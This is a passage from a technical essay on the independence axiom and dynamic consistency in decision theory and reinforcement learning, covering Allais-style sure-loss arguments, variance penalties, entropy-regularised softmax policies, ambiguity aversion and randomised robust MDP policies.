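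Someone who rejects independence can reject one of the two conditions, so the argument needs some independent reason to accept them. Sure losses may provide one. The agents at the gate could avoid theirs by foreseeing their later choices and not paying to bind themselves. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, generalises an argument by Howard Raiffa in which foresight doesn't help. It uses the original Allais gambles:

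| Gamble | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Suppose a fair coin gives such a person gamble 2 on heads and gamble 3 on tails. After the toss, they can pay $1 to exchange gamble 2 for gamble 1, or gamble 3 for gamble 4, and they pay in both cases. Before the toss, this plan offers a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, minus the dollar. They would have the same chances without paying if they never exchanged. The person makes only one decision, so they have no later change of mind to foresee.

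Gustafsson assumes that a rational agent never follows a plan if it prefers another available plan, and that rational preferences never make this rule impossible to obey. A resolute agent would refuse both exchanges, but at each decision it would reject the option it prefers. The argument counts against the Allais preferences in particular. Gustafsson needs notably stronger assumptions to derive the version of independence that expected utility requires.

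Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, raises a different problem, which the gate example can illustrate. Once the gate is open, the agent is indifferent between the gamble and a certain $2,667. But beforehand, it values a plan to gamble at 444 and a plan to take the $2,667 at only 381. If the agent could take $400 and skip the gate, it would still go to the gate if the gamble were behind it, but would take the $400 if the $2,667 were there. So the agent's first choice changes when one option is replaced with another that it will consider equally good once the gate is open.

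If both options are behind the gate, the value of going there depends on how the agent will break the tie. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* treats such ties as central to Seidenfeld's argument and finds the argument much more persuasive on this reading. An agent could break ties in favour of its original plan, but then it would no longer treat the tied options as interchangeable. Seidenfeld concludes that if we have to weaken the theory, we should give up the requirement of a complete ranking instead of independence.

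### Risks already faced

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) rejects Hammond's first condition. Machina argues that a risk the agent has already faced can still affect what it wants, even if the bad result didn't happen. When the gate opens, the agent should therefore compare the complete lotteries it faced at the start, worth 444 and 429. It still prefers to gamble, so it follows its plan without acting against its preferences.

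Edward McClennen's resolute agent behaves in the same way, but for a different reason. As Lotito explains, it carries out its plan even if that means making a choice it would not otherwise prefer. This agent breaks Gustafsson's rule. Machina's agent avoids breaking the rule only if we accept that its preference between the same two options can depend on the risks it has faced.

Both replies require the agent to know what those risks were. If the gate had opened with probability 90%, the plan to take the $3,000 would have been worth about 2,455 and the plan to gamble 2,250. Two agents with the same options now but different odds at the gate should therefore choose differently, and an agent that has forgotten the odds can't tell which option to choose. It is also unclear how far back the agent should look, because there were other risks before the gate.

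*Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (Hill, 2013), which studies choices without known probabilities, suggests an answer. Hill argues that plans need to agree with later preferences only in the situations the person actually envisaged, which may differ from the ones a theorist picks out. At the gate, the natural starting point would be when the agent made its plan. An agent that had never considered the gate would have no plan that its choice there could contradict.

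*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) questions whether the losses show any irrationality. If someone values a certain spread of risk as an end in itself, judging them only by the money they end up with leaves out part of what they want. This reply is more convincing for people who care about risk for its own sake than for a designer who adopted a risk penalty only as a convenient way to get good outcomes.

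### After the coin has landed

Machina's best-known example is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to simply giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again.

Suppose the mother scores each option by the smaller of the two children's chances. Giving Abigail the treat scores 0 and a new toss scores 1/2, so a naive mother tosses again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so neither child ever gets the treat. A sophisticated mother who can toss as often as she likes cannot expect to follow any plan for handing over the treat. If she has time for only three tosses, she can let the third one decide, because she will have no better option afterwards.

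Machina answers that Benjamin has already had his chance. Giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss differs from simply choosing her. If the history includes the toss, the mother can assign a high utility to following its result and a low one to ignoring it. She then has no reason to toss again, and her preferences may even satisfy independence.

The constrained problem from the previous section has the same weakness. LL, LR and RL earn an $r_1$ of 1, 3 and 0, and the best plan is to play LR or RL with equal probability. But if the first action is L, playing R as planned will certainly break the constraint. An agent that reconsiders the problem at that point would do best to choose L instead.

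| Agent | What it does | Expected $r_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | ½LL + ½RL | 0.5 |
| Sophisticated | Always LL | 1 |
| Resolute | ½LR + ½RL | 1.5 |

The naive agent does worse than if it had never randomised.

A random plan is safe if the draw leaves nothing more to decide, as when a machine hands the treat to whichever child the coin picks. Otherwise the agent needs a reason to accept the result, such as the chances it has already given, or it must be unable to reconsider. An agent with the earlier reward $r_1 + 1.5r_2$ is indifferent between LR and RL, which tie for best, so it will play R after L and L after R. But it has no reason to make the initial toss fair, or to toss a coin at all.

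### A penalty on variance

Bowling and colleagues describe a similar problem for a learning agent. The environment first gives a random reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the two first rewards are equally likely and the agent maximises the mean of its total reward minus $\beta$ times the variance, the deterministic policies have these scores:

| Second reward | Possible totals | Score |
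|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | $1.5 - \beta/4$ |
| Opposite of the first | 1 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | $0.5 - \beta/4$ |
| Same as the first | 0 or 2 | $1 - \beta$ |

Randomising never helps under a variance penalty, so one of these four is best. Choosing the opposite of the first reward beats always choosing 1 when $1 > 1.5 - \beta/4$, that is, when $\beta > 2$.

Suppose $\beta = 4$ and the first reward is 1. The agent planned to choose 0 in this case, but with no uncertainty left, it prefers a certain total of 2 to a certain total of 1. A naive agent therefore always chooses 1 and scores 0.5, whereas following the plan would score 1. A sophisticated agent does no better, because its only decision comes after the first reward. It would give up as much as 0.5 to commit to the plan in advance.

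Bowling and colleagues attribute the agent's change of mind only to a violation of temporal γ-indifference, but it also violates independence. Here 10 denotes a history with a first reward of 1 and a second of 0, and the other histories are written the same way. The agent prefers 11 to 10. If we mix each half and half with 01, the mixture containing 11 scores 0.5 and the one containing 10 scores 1, so the preference reverses. The policies "always 1" and "opposite of the first" produce these two mixtures, respectively, because the environment chooses the first reward at random.

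Temporal γ-indifference fails too, because no single value of $\gamma(t)$ works for every $A$ and $B$. Suppose the transition $t$ gives a reward of 1. If $A$ is an even chance of a total of 0 or 2 and $B$ is a certain total of 1, they have the same mean but different variances, so the two sides of the axiom can be equally good only if $\gamma(t) = 1$. Now let $A$ be a certain total of 1 and $B$ a certain total of 0. With $\gamma(t) = 1$, one side is an even chance of 2 or 0, which scores $1 - \beta$, and the other is a certain total of 1, which scores 1.

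So two axioms fail. Adding information to the state can't restore independence, because the variance, $E[G^2] - (E[G])^2$, contains a squared expectation that makes the score nonlinear in the lottery.

### Adding past rewards to the state

Knowing its accumulated reward can help the agent find and keep the best plan, but we also have to fix the number $\eta$ in the earlier formula, which takes the largest value of $E[G - \beta(G-\eta)^2]$ over all $\eta$. Otherwise, an agent that knows it has 1 and applies the original score will still choose a total of 2. The maximising $\eta$ is the mean of the plan, which is 1 here. With $\beta = 4$ and $\eta = 1$, totals of 0, 1 and 2 are worth −4, 1 and −2, so an agent that has 1 chooses a reward of 0, and an agent that has 0 chooses a reward of 1. The agent is maximising the expected utility of its total, so it has no reason to abandon the plan. But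 under this utility, a certain total of 2 is worth less than a certain total of 1, contrary to the original objective. The designer also has to find the right $\eta$, for example by solving the problem for several values and comparing the results.

A lottery has weighted utility $v$ when the differences between its payoffs and $v$, each multiplied by its probability and weight, sum to zero. If we fix $v$ at 444, the value of the original plan, this sum is about 2,667 for the gamble and 2,556 for the $3,000 when the gate opens, so the agent still prefers to gamble. It reverses its plan only if it recalculates $v$ at the gate.

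Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, study this approach more generally. They add a quantity called *stock* to the state. Without discounting, it is a chosen starting amount plus all the rewards so far. With discounting, it is updated by

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma},$$

which keeps past and future rewards on the same scale. Their method works backward, but for each state and stock it keeps the whole distribution of future returns instead of only the average. The agent picks the action for which the distribution of stock plus future return scores best.

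This method handles expected utilities of the total return, including goals such as keeping the total near a target. It can also handle CVaR, the average of the worst cases, if the designer chooses a suitable starting stock. That choice serves the same purpose as fixing $\eta$. Ávila Pires and colleagues used the method to train a neural network to play the Atari game Pong, and could make the same trained agent aim for different final scores by changing the stock.

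For some objectives, the agent doesn't need to know its past rewards. The lecture notes in ENS Lyon's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) state that adding the same amount to every return leaves rankings by expected utility unchanged only if the utility is linear or exponential. An exponential utility can penalise risk and still keep the agent to its plans. In the example, however, an agent with this utility always chooses a second reward of 1, because it prefers more reward whatever came first, so it doesn't follow the plan that the variance penalty was meant to produce.

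The notes also point out that we can compute a policy's variance backward if we keep track of both $E[G]$ and $E[G^2]$, but not from later variances alone. We can then evaluate a given policy one step at a time, but we can't choose the best policy that way, because the best action after one result may depend on what the agent would have done after another.

### Recursive preferences and commitment

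Another fix is to give the agent *recursive* preferences. The agent then assigns a value to each situation it may face next and combines these values. Once the gate is open, the $3,000 is worth 3,000 and the gamble is worth 2,667. Before the gate opens, a 25% chance of the $3,000 is worth 429 and a 25% chance of the gamble is worth 381. The agent prefers the $3,000 at both points, so it plans to take the money and does.

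However, the agent now cares about when it learns the result. It values a 20% chance of $4,000 at $444 if a single draw decides everything, but at only $381 if the gate comes first. It would therefore pay up to about $63 to combine the two draws, although this doesn't change its odds. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) show more generally, in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, that standard models can't always combine consistent plans, indifference to when risk resolves, and a separation between attitudes to time and attitudes to risk.

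*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) allows recursive preferences to depend on the past. For example, a person's tolerance for risk may depend on how much they have consumed. Haskell takes dynamic consistency as an axiom: if one plan continues at least as well as another in every possible next state, it must be at least as good now. The paper then derives the smallest state that holds what the agent needs to remember. Two histories share a state if they end in the same physical situation, each continuation has the same value to the agent after either history, and this stays true after any further step they have in common.

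This works for interactions of fixed length in which past events change what the agent wants, but not for a variance penalty on the total, where events that never happened can matter too. Suppose $\beta = 1$, the first reward is 1, and the agent must now choose 0 or 1. The better choice is whichever it would have made after a first reward of 0, so the agent can't identify it from a summary of what actually happened.

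The remaining repair is for the agent to choose the whole policy judged best at the start and keep to it. The table compares which objectives each approach can handle.

| Objective | Past rewards in the state | Recursive preferences | Committing to a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of the total | Yes | Yes, with enough memory | Yes |
| CVaR of the total | Yes, with a suitable starting stock | Only a step-by-step version | Yes |
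| Mean minus variance of the total | Yes, with $\eta$ fixed | Only a step-by-step version | Yes |
| Constraint on an average | Not in general, because ties may remain | Not in general | Yes |
| Following a fair toss | Not from rewards alone | Yes, if the history records the toss | Yes |

Commitment works for any objective that has a best policy from the start, but the agent has to compare complete policies, which is much harder in a large problem than working backward. It also has to stick to its chosen policy without recalculating. If a designer trains a policy on the mean and variance of whole episodes and then fixes it, the agent will choose 0 after a first reward of 1, as planned. But if the designer adds a planner that applies the same score again after each step, the agent will choose 1 instead.

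## Does it matter who supplies the randomness?

So far, the value of a random choice has not depended on who makes it. But many widely used reinforcement learning algorithms add a bonus to a policy's value for spreading the agent's own choices over several actions, so the policy can be worth more than any of those actions. This violates independence, which requires the utility of a mixture to be the average of the utilities of its parts.

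The bonus is proportional to the entropy $H(\pi)$ of the action probabilities, calculated as for state visits but with natural logarithms. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there, the value of being in $s$ is

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) + \frac{1}{\beta} H(\pi).$$

A smaller $\beta$ gives a larger bonus. The best policy under this formula is the *softmax* or *Boltzmann* policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. For example, if two actions are worth 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, the policy chooses the better one with probability 0.73. The average action value is 0.73 and the bonus is 0.58, so the policy is worth 1.31, compared with 1 for always choosing the better action.

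In the L/R environment, suppose LL and RR are each worth 1 and $\beta = 1$. If a designer tosses a fair coin and tells the agent to always play L or always play R, the resulting lottery is worth 1. If the agent makes its first choice at random and then repeats it, the lottery over histories is the same, but the agent's own randomising adds $\ln 2$, so the policy is worth 1.69.

Keeping the softmax policy but dropping the bonus creates another problem. A choice between actions worth 1 and 0 would be worth only 0.73, so the agent would be better off without the second action. Pitis used softmax policies in part of his 2023 work on combining objectives, but said his reasons were practical and a clear justification was still needed. His paper *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* offers such a justification.

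### Axioms for chance and axioms for choice

Pitis distinguishes two kinds of randomness. At a *chance node*, the environment imposes an outcome on the agent. At a *choice node*, the agent selects an action and could still select a different one. In 1979, David Kreps gave a formal account of why people value keeping their options open. Someone booking a restaurant for tomorrow, unsure what they will want, may prefer a menu with fish and meat to one with only their current favourite. Pitis similarly suggests that a choice can be worth more than any fixed lottery over its outcomes.

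He applies independence only to lotteries that pick a deterministic plan before the agent begins. Together with dynamic consistency, this determines the value of every deterministic plan, but not the value of a state where the agent chooses at random. He assumes that the agent still averages over the environment's next states in the usual way, and adds four conditions on the agent's choices. Write $q_a$ for the value of action $a$ and $V(B)$ for the value of choosing from the set of actions $B$. If $a$ is the only action, $V(\{a\}) = q_a$.

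- *Policy IIA*: the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values.
- *Value IIA*: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose without it, $V(B) - V(B \setminus \{a\})$.
- *Policy monotonicity*: a better action has a higher probability.
- *Value monotonicity*: improving an action never lowers the value of the choice.

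IIA, or "independence of irrelevant alternatives", is a condition from Duncan Luce's 1959 theory of choice about how making a third action available affects the choice between two others. Despite the similar name, it differs from the independence axiom, which is about how mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery affects the preference between them.

Under Policy IIA, an engineer can add or remove actions without changing the relative frequencies of the others. The common exploration rule *ε-greedy*, which usually takes the best action and occasionally picks one at random, violates this condition. If $a$ is better than $b$ and nothing else is available, the agent chooses $a$ far more often. Once a still better action $c$ is added, the agent chooses $a$ and $b$ equally often, although their values haven't changed.

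### Deriving softmax and the entropy bonus

Pitis proves that with three or more actions and discount factors below 1, the four conditions hold if and only if the agent uses a softmax policy and values its choices with the entropy bonus, for some $\beta > 0$.

The softmax policy comes from Policy IIA. Let $\psi(d)$ be the ratio between the probabilities of two actions when the first is worth $d$ more than the second. For three actions, the ratio of the first to the third is the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third, so

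$$\psi(d_1 + d_2) = \psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2).$$

By policy monotonicity, $\psi$ is increasing, and the only increasing functions with this property are the exponentials $\psi(d) = e^{\beta d}$ with $\beta > 0$. This gives the policy but not yet its value.

By Value IIA, the loss from removing an action can be written as a function $f(p)$ of the probability $p$ of choosing it. With two actions, chosen with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, we can start from either one and add the other:

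$$V = q_1 + f(1-p) = q_2 + f(p).$$

Under a softmax policy, $q_1$ exceeds $q_2$ by $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so $f(p)$ must exceed $f(1-p)$ by the same amount. The function $f(p) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1-p)$ meets this condition, and still does if we add any function $h(p)$ that takes the same value at $p$ and $1-p$.

A third action rules out these additions. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities of actions 2 and 3 when all three are available. Start with action 1, then add the other two in either order. While action 3 is missing, action 2 has probability $x/(1-y)$, and while action 2 is missing, action 3 has probability $y/(1-x)$. Both orders have to lead to the same total:

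$$f(x) + f\!\left(\frac{y}{1-x}\right) = f(y) + f\!\left(\frac{x}{1-y}\right).$$

The logarithms cancel, so $h$ must satisfy this equation too. Removing an action that the agent never chooses makes no difference, so $h(0) = 0$. The monotonicity conditions also ensure that $h$ is continuous. Suppose its largest value is $M > 0$, at some probability $p_0$. Set $y = p_0$ and $x = p_0(1-p_0)$. The right side is then $2M$, so both terms on the left must equal $M$, including $h(p_0(1-p_0))$. Repeating this step gives a sequence of probabilities that approach 0, with $h$ equal to $M$ at each one. But $h$ is continuous and $h(0) = 0$, so $M$ can't be positive. The same argument shows that $h$ is never negative, so $h = 0$ everywhere.

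Now add the actions one at a time, using $f(p) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1-p)$. The logarithms combine into

$$V = q_1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi_1 = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_a e^{\beta q_a}.$$

We could have started with any action, so $q_a - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi_a$ is the same number $V$ for all of them. Averaging it over the policy gives the average value plus $\frac{1}{\beta}H(\pi)$, which is the entropy bonus. If we use this $V$ for the next state in the ordinary recursive formula, we get the *soft Bellman equation*:

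$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s',a')}\right].$$

As $\beta$ grows, the logarithm approaches the value of the best action and the equation approaches the ordinary Bellman equation.

### Three equally good actions

We can check the result with three actions worth 1 each and $\beta = 1$. The choice among them is worth $\ln(3e) = 1 + \ln 3$, or about 2.10. Removing one action lowers this to $1 + \ln 2$, or about 1.69, a drop of $\ln 1.5$. The formula for $f$ then gives the removed action a choice probability of $1 - e^{-\ln 1.5} = 1/3$, as expected for one of three equal actions.

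Other ways of valuing a choice fail one of the conditions:

| Value of the choice ($\beta = 1$) | Three actions worth 1 | Actions worth 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the best action | 1 | 1 |
| Average under softmax | 1 | 0.73 |
| Mellowmax, $\ln$ of the average of $e^{q_a}$ | 1 | 0.62 |
| Average under softmax plus entropy | 2.10 | 1.31 |

The second and third rows violate Value IIA. In both, removing one of several equally good actions does not reduce the value, but the probability of that action is 1/3 if there are three and 1/2 if there are two. The first row, the ordinary Bellman equation, satisfies Value IIA when there are no ties. It violates policy monotonicity because the agent never chooses the second-best or third-best action, even though the second-best is better.

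The theorem doesn't apply to the L/R environment because each decision there has only two actions. With two actions, any increasing function of the difference between their values can determine the choice probabilities. The same is true when people compare two outputs of a language model. Policy IIA therefore doesn't require softmax for these comparisons, although softmax is a natural model of them.

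### Is the ability to choose worth anything?

Pitis says he takes it as a premise that an agent should value having a choice; the theorem doesn't show this. The bonus comes from spreading choices across actions, not from the freedom to change course. An agent that always picks the first of three equally good actions has that freedom but gets no bonus, and its policy is worth 1. Choosing evenly among the same three actions is worth 2.10.

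For Kreps, by contrast, extra options are valuable because the person will learn something before choosing. This can produce the same formula. Suppose that just before acting, the agent sees an independent random change in the value of each action, drawn from a bell-like Gumbel distribution with mean zero. If it then takes the best action, its choice probabilities are softmax and its expected value is exactly $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_a e^{\beta q_a}$. Economists arrived at softmax this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that in their models people choose deterministically, and their choices look random only because the economist can't observe everything that affects their tastes.

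On this reading, chance supplies all the randomness. The agent maximises an ordinary expected utility, and independence can hold throughout. But if the changes are only errors in the agent's estimates, taking the action with the highest estimate doesn't bring the extra value, and the formula overstates what the agent will get.

Value IIA is also a strong assumption. Pitis acknowledges that the argument depends heavily on it, and shows that we can replace it with a condition that is easier to interpret. The condition is that if an action's value rises slightly, the value of the choice rises by that amount times the action's probability. This would hold if the agent chose its probabilities to maximise their average value plus some smooth bonus that depended only on the probabilities. With a softmax policy, the bonus must then be entropy. Someone who thinks there should be no bonus has no reason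 to accept the condition.

Policy IIA is questionable when the randomness reflects uncertainty. *Thompson sampling* chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. In an example from Pitis, action $a$ is worth 2 or 5, action $b$ is worth 0 or 4, and all four combinations are equally likely. Since $a$ is better in three of them, the agent chooses $a$ three times as often as $b$. If we add an action $c$ that is always worth 3, $c$ is best when $a$ is worth 2 and $b$ is worth 0, so the agent now chooses $a$ only twice as often as $b$. This violates Policy IIA, but for a good reason, since $c$ replaces $a$ only when $a$ was the better of two poor options.

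### Duplicate actions

The best-known problem with policy IIA involves actions that resemble each other. Pitis considers a language model that chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of them paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives each answer the same probability, so the paraphrases together get about 91% and the distinct answer only 9%. Duplicates also increase the entropy bonus. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the value of a choice between two distinct answers. Adding nine paraphrases of one of them raises the bonus to $\ln 11$, or 2.40, although they offer nothing new.

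One remedy is to group similar answers and choose a group first, then an answer within it, with a smaller $\beta$ for the first choice. If that $\beta$ is half the one used within groups, the paraphrases together get 76%, and their share falls to 50% as it approaches zero. But the designer has to decide which answers belong together, since the axioms don't determine the grouping.

### Choosing β

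The axioms don't determine $\beta$ either. If we multiply all rewards by 10 and divide $\beta$ by 10, the policy stays the same, so we can infer only the product of $\beta$ and the reward scale from the agent's choices. Once we fix the scale, $\beta$ determines how much reward an agent would give up to choose between two equally good actions instead of having one imposed, which is at most $(\ln 2)/\beta$. We can't infer this amount from how the agent ranks imposed lotteries, so the designer has to specify it separately.

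A low $\beta$ can even leave the soft Bellman equation without a solution. Pitis gives an example with one state and two actions. The safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and the risky one has a reward of −25 and a discount factor of 2, which his earlier axioms permit. An agent that always plays safe gets 20, and that is the best it can do. A softmax agent, however, always chooses the risky action with some probability. Call the two probabilities $x$ for safe and $y$ for risky. If the equation has a solution $V$, then

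$$x = e^{\beta(10 + 0.5V - V)}, \qquad y = e^{\beta(-25 + 2V - V)}, \qquad x^2 y = e^{-5\beta}.$$

Since $x$ and $y$ add up to 1, $x^2 y$ can't exceed 4/27, its value when $x = 2/3$. A solution therefore requires $e^{-5\beta} \le 4/27$, so $\beta$ must be at least about 0.382. Below that, the agent chooses the risky action too often and the value grows without limit. The problem disappears if the far future stops mattering under every policy, a condition from Pitis's 2019 paper. The example violates this condition because an agent that always chose the risky action would care twice as much about each step as about the one before.

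### A preference or a training device?

Many people who use the bonus don't think of it as part of the goal. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Williams and Peng introduced it in 1991 as a practical trick to keep a learning agent from settling on one action too early. Decision-theoretic justifications came decades later. An agent that has tried only a few actions may have poor estimates of the others, so it helps to make the agent try them. This reason no longer applies once the estimates are good.

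If the designer cares only about reward, the entropy bonus can make the policy worse. Pitis shows that lowering $\beta$, which gives entropy more weight, never raises the actual expected return. Suppose one policy is best with a small weight on entropy and another is best with a large weight. The second must have at least as much entropy, or it would not become the better one as the weight rises. If it also had a higher return, it would beat the first policy at the small weight too. With $n$ actions and a discount factor of at most $\gamma$, the loss in return is at most $\ln n / (\beta(1-\gamma))$. For two actions, $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is 0.69.

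We can tell the two views apart by asking whether a designer would keep the bonus for an agent that knows the exact value of every action in an environment that never changes. A designer who would remove it was using it as a training device, which doesn't conflict with independence, but one who would keep it has a preference that needs a defence such as Pitis's.

When companies fine-tune language models on human feedback, they usually replace the bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_0$, often the original model. The resulting policy chooses actions in proportion to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta q_a}$. If the reference is uniform, the mellowmax row of the table gives the value of the choice, which never exceeds the value of the best action. The objective still favours randomising. With three actions worth 1 and $\beta = 1$, choosing evenly scores 1 and always choosing the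 same action scores $1 - \ln 3$, or about −0.10. But the penalty is meant to limit how far the model changes, and it doesn't make choosing valuable in itself. The objective also handles duplicates better if the reference policy does. If the reference gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 1/2, so does the resulting policy when all the answers are equally good.

A further justification does without any value of choosing. We can write the average plus the entropy bonus as a worst case:

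$$\sum_a \pi_a q_a + \frac{1}{\beta}H(\pi) = \min_{\rho}\; \sum_a \pi_a\Big[q_a - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\rho_a\Big],$$

where $\rho$ can be any probability distribution over the actions. Imagine that an opponent chooses $\rho$ and so adds $-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\rho_a$ to the value of each action. The opponent can add less to one action only by adding more to others. An agent that always takes the same action gets no addition, because the opponent sets $\rho$ to 1 for that action. An agent that spreads its choices is sure to gain something on average. So the softmax policy protects the agent when its rewards are uncertain in this particular way, and it doesn't matter who tosses the coin as long as the opponent can't see the result.

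### Betting on an unknown urn

Unknown probabilities give a simpler reason to randomise. An urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and you win if you correctly guess the colour of the next ball drawn. Your chance of winning is the share of red balls, $x$, if you bet on red and $1-x$ if you bet on black, and either could be 0. If you toss a fair coin to choose the colour, your chance is $\frac12 x + \frac12(1-x) = \frac12$ whatever the urn contains. Howard Raiffa pointed this out in 1961.

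Someone who ranks options by their worst case therefore strictly prefers the coin toss to both of the bets it chooses between, which violates independence. This is the minimum of two linear functions again, as in the earlier example with Ann and Ben. But the result depends on when we take the worst case:

$$\min_x \Big[\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12(1-x)\Big] = \tfrac12, \qquad \tfrac12 \min_x x + \tfrac12 \min_x (1-x) = 0.$$

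On the left, the urn's composition is the same for both results of the toss. On the right, we take the worst composition separately for each result, as if someone could refill the urn after seeing the coin.

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann assumed in 1963 that people are indifferent to whether a coin toss comes before or after an event with unknown probability. They also assumed independence, and showed that a person who satisfies their axioms acts as if they had a single probability for red. For such a person, tossing a coin to choose between the two bets can't be better than taking the better bet. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler weakened independence so that it applies only when the third option has known odds. They also assumed that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either one. A person who satisfies these weaker axioms has a set of possible probabilities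 and ranks options by their lowest expected utility over that set.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, the colour of the ball drawn from the urn determines a lottery, and the coin toss then settles the prize. The theory implies a preference for tossing the coin before the draw only if we also assume that the order doesn't matter. Later models relax this assumption. Kota Saito's 2015 model has a number for how far a person believes that randomising removes the effects of uncertainty, so the coin toss can be worth anything from 0 to 1/2 in the urn example. In Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang's 2020 model, a person may think that part of what is unknown about the probabilities is settled before the toss and part after it, and the toss protects only against the part settled beforehand. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) describes people for whom randomising in advance never helps and may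 do harm, because it can change how they perceive the uncertainty.

The order also matters if the agent reconsiders after the toss. Once the coin has selected red, the agent holds a bet whose chance of winning could be zero, so it would trade that bet for a known 10% chance, even though it valued the original plan at 50%. It could also toss the coin again, like the mother with the indivisible treat.

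### When robust policies have to be random

A *robust Markov decision process* models an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities. The designer specifies a set of possible probabilities, for example those consistent with a dataset, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return. Whether the agent should randomise depends on how the unknown probabilities for different actions are related.

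Suppose first that each action has its own urn. Betting on red means drawing from one urn and betting on black means drawing from another, with unrelated contents. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances of winning and the agent chooses the first bet with probability $x$, its worst case is

$$\min_{p_1, p_2}\,[x p_1 + (1-x)p_2] = x \min p_1 + (1-x)\min p_2.$$

This is an average of the two worst cases, so no coin toss beats the better action. Researchers call such a set *(s,a)-rectangular*, because the probabilities for each state-action pair can vary independently. In an *s-rectangular* set, the probabilities vary independently between states but may be linked between actions in the same state. The single urn is an example, because red is bad exactly when black is good, and the coin toss helps in that case.

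This condition has practical consequences. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) studies these problems because a policy computed from estimated probabilities can perform badly if the estimates are slightly wrong. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) credits that paper with showing that, under s-rectangularity, randomised policies can have a better worst case and an optimal one can be computed in polynomial time. It also reports conditions under which some deterministic policy is still optimal. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with $s$-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), every optimal policy for more general ambiguity sets may have to be randomised and depend on the history. Even evaluating one fixed policy is then NP-hard.

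Grand-Clément (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example that combines the urn with learning. At every second step, the agent chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its policies have these worst-case returns:

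| Policy | Worst-case return |
|---|---|
| Always the same action | 0 |
| Choose by a fair coin toss every time | 2.37 |
| Start with a fixed action, then use whichever works | 3.84 |
| Start with a coin toss, then use whichever works | 4.29 |

Most of the gain comes from learning, and the agent doesn't need to randomize after its first choice. The result changes if each action can lead to the good state with any probability between 0 and 1, as long as the two actions' probabilities add up to 1. In the worst case both probabilities are 1/2, so the agent has nothing to learn. No policy can then guarantee more than 2.37, and tossing a coin every time achieves it. Grand-Clément shows that, in general, the agent doesn't need to remember its history if the set of possible transition probabilities is s-rectangular, closed and convex.

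When different states share an unknown probability, the agent may also fail to keep to its plan. In a simplified version of another of Grand-Clément's examples, a fair coin in the environment sends the agent to state A or state B. An unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 affects both. A is worth $1-p$. In B, the agent can take 0 for certain or a gamble worth $2p-1$. If it gambles with probability $z$, its expected value from the start is

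$$\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12 z(2p-1).$$

The worst case is always at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$, where this equals $\frac12(1-z)$ or $\frac12 z$. The best plan is therefore to gamble half the time, which guarantees 1/4. Gambling helps because the gamble does well exactly when A does badly. But once the agent is in B, A no longer matters, and the agent prefers the certain 0 because the gamble could be worth −1.

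An s-rectangular set removes the conflict by treating the $p$ in A and the $p$ in B as separate numbers. The agent then takes the certain 0 in B and keeps to this plan. But if the two numbers are in fact the same, the agent guards against a combination that can't occur and gives up the guarantee of 1/4.

Grand-Clément says that a randomised policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, and that this may be hard to explain to the people who have to use the policy, for example to choose medical treatments. In the urn example, the freedom that Pitis values is a drawback, because an agent that changes its bet after the toss loses its guarantee. The agent therefore has a reason to let someone else toss the coin and place the bet.

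## What should an agent do when its preferences between policies form a cycle?

Almost all the objectives discussed so far rank policies transitively. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, every policy loses to another, and "the best policy" has no obvious meaning. The main proposal in the literature is to choose among the three at random, with probabilities set so that no policy beats the mixture more than half the time.

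### Where cycles come from

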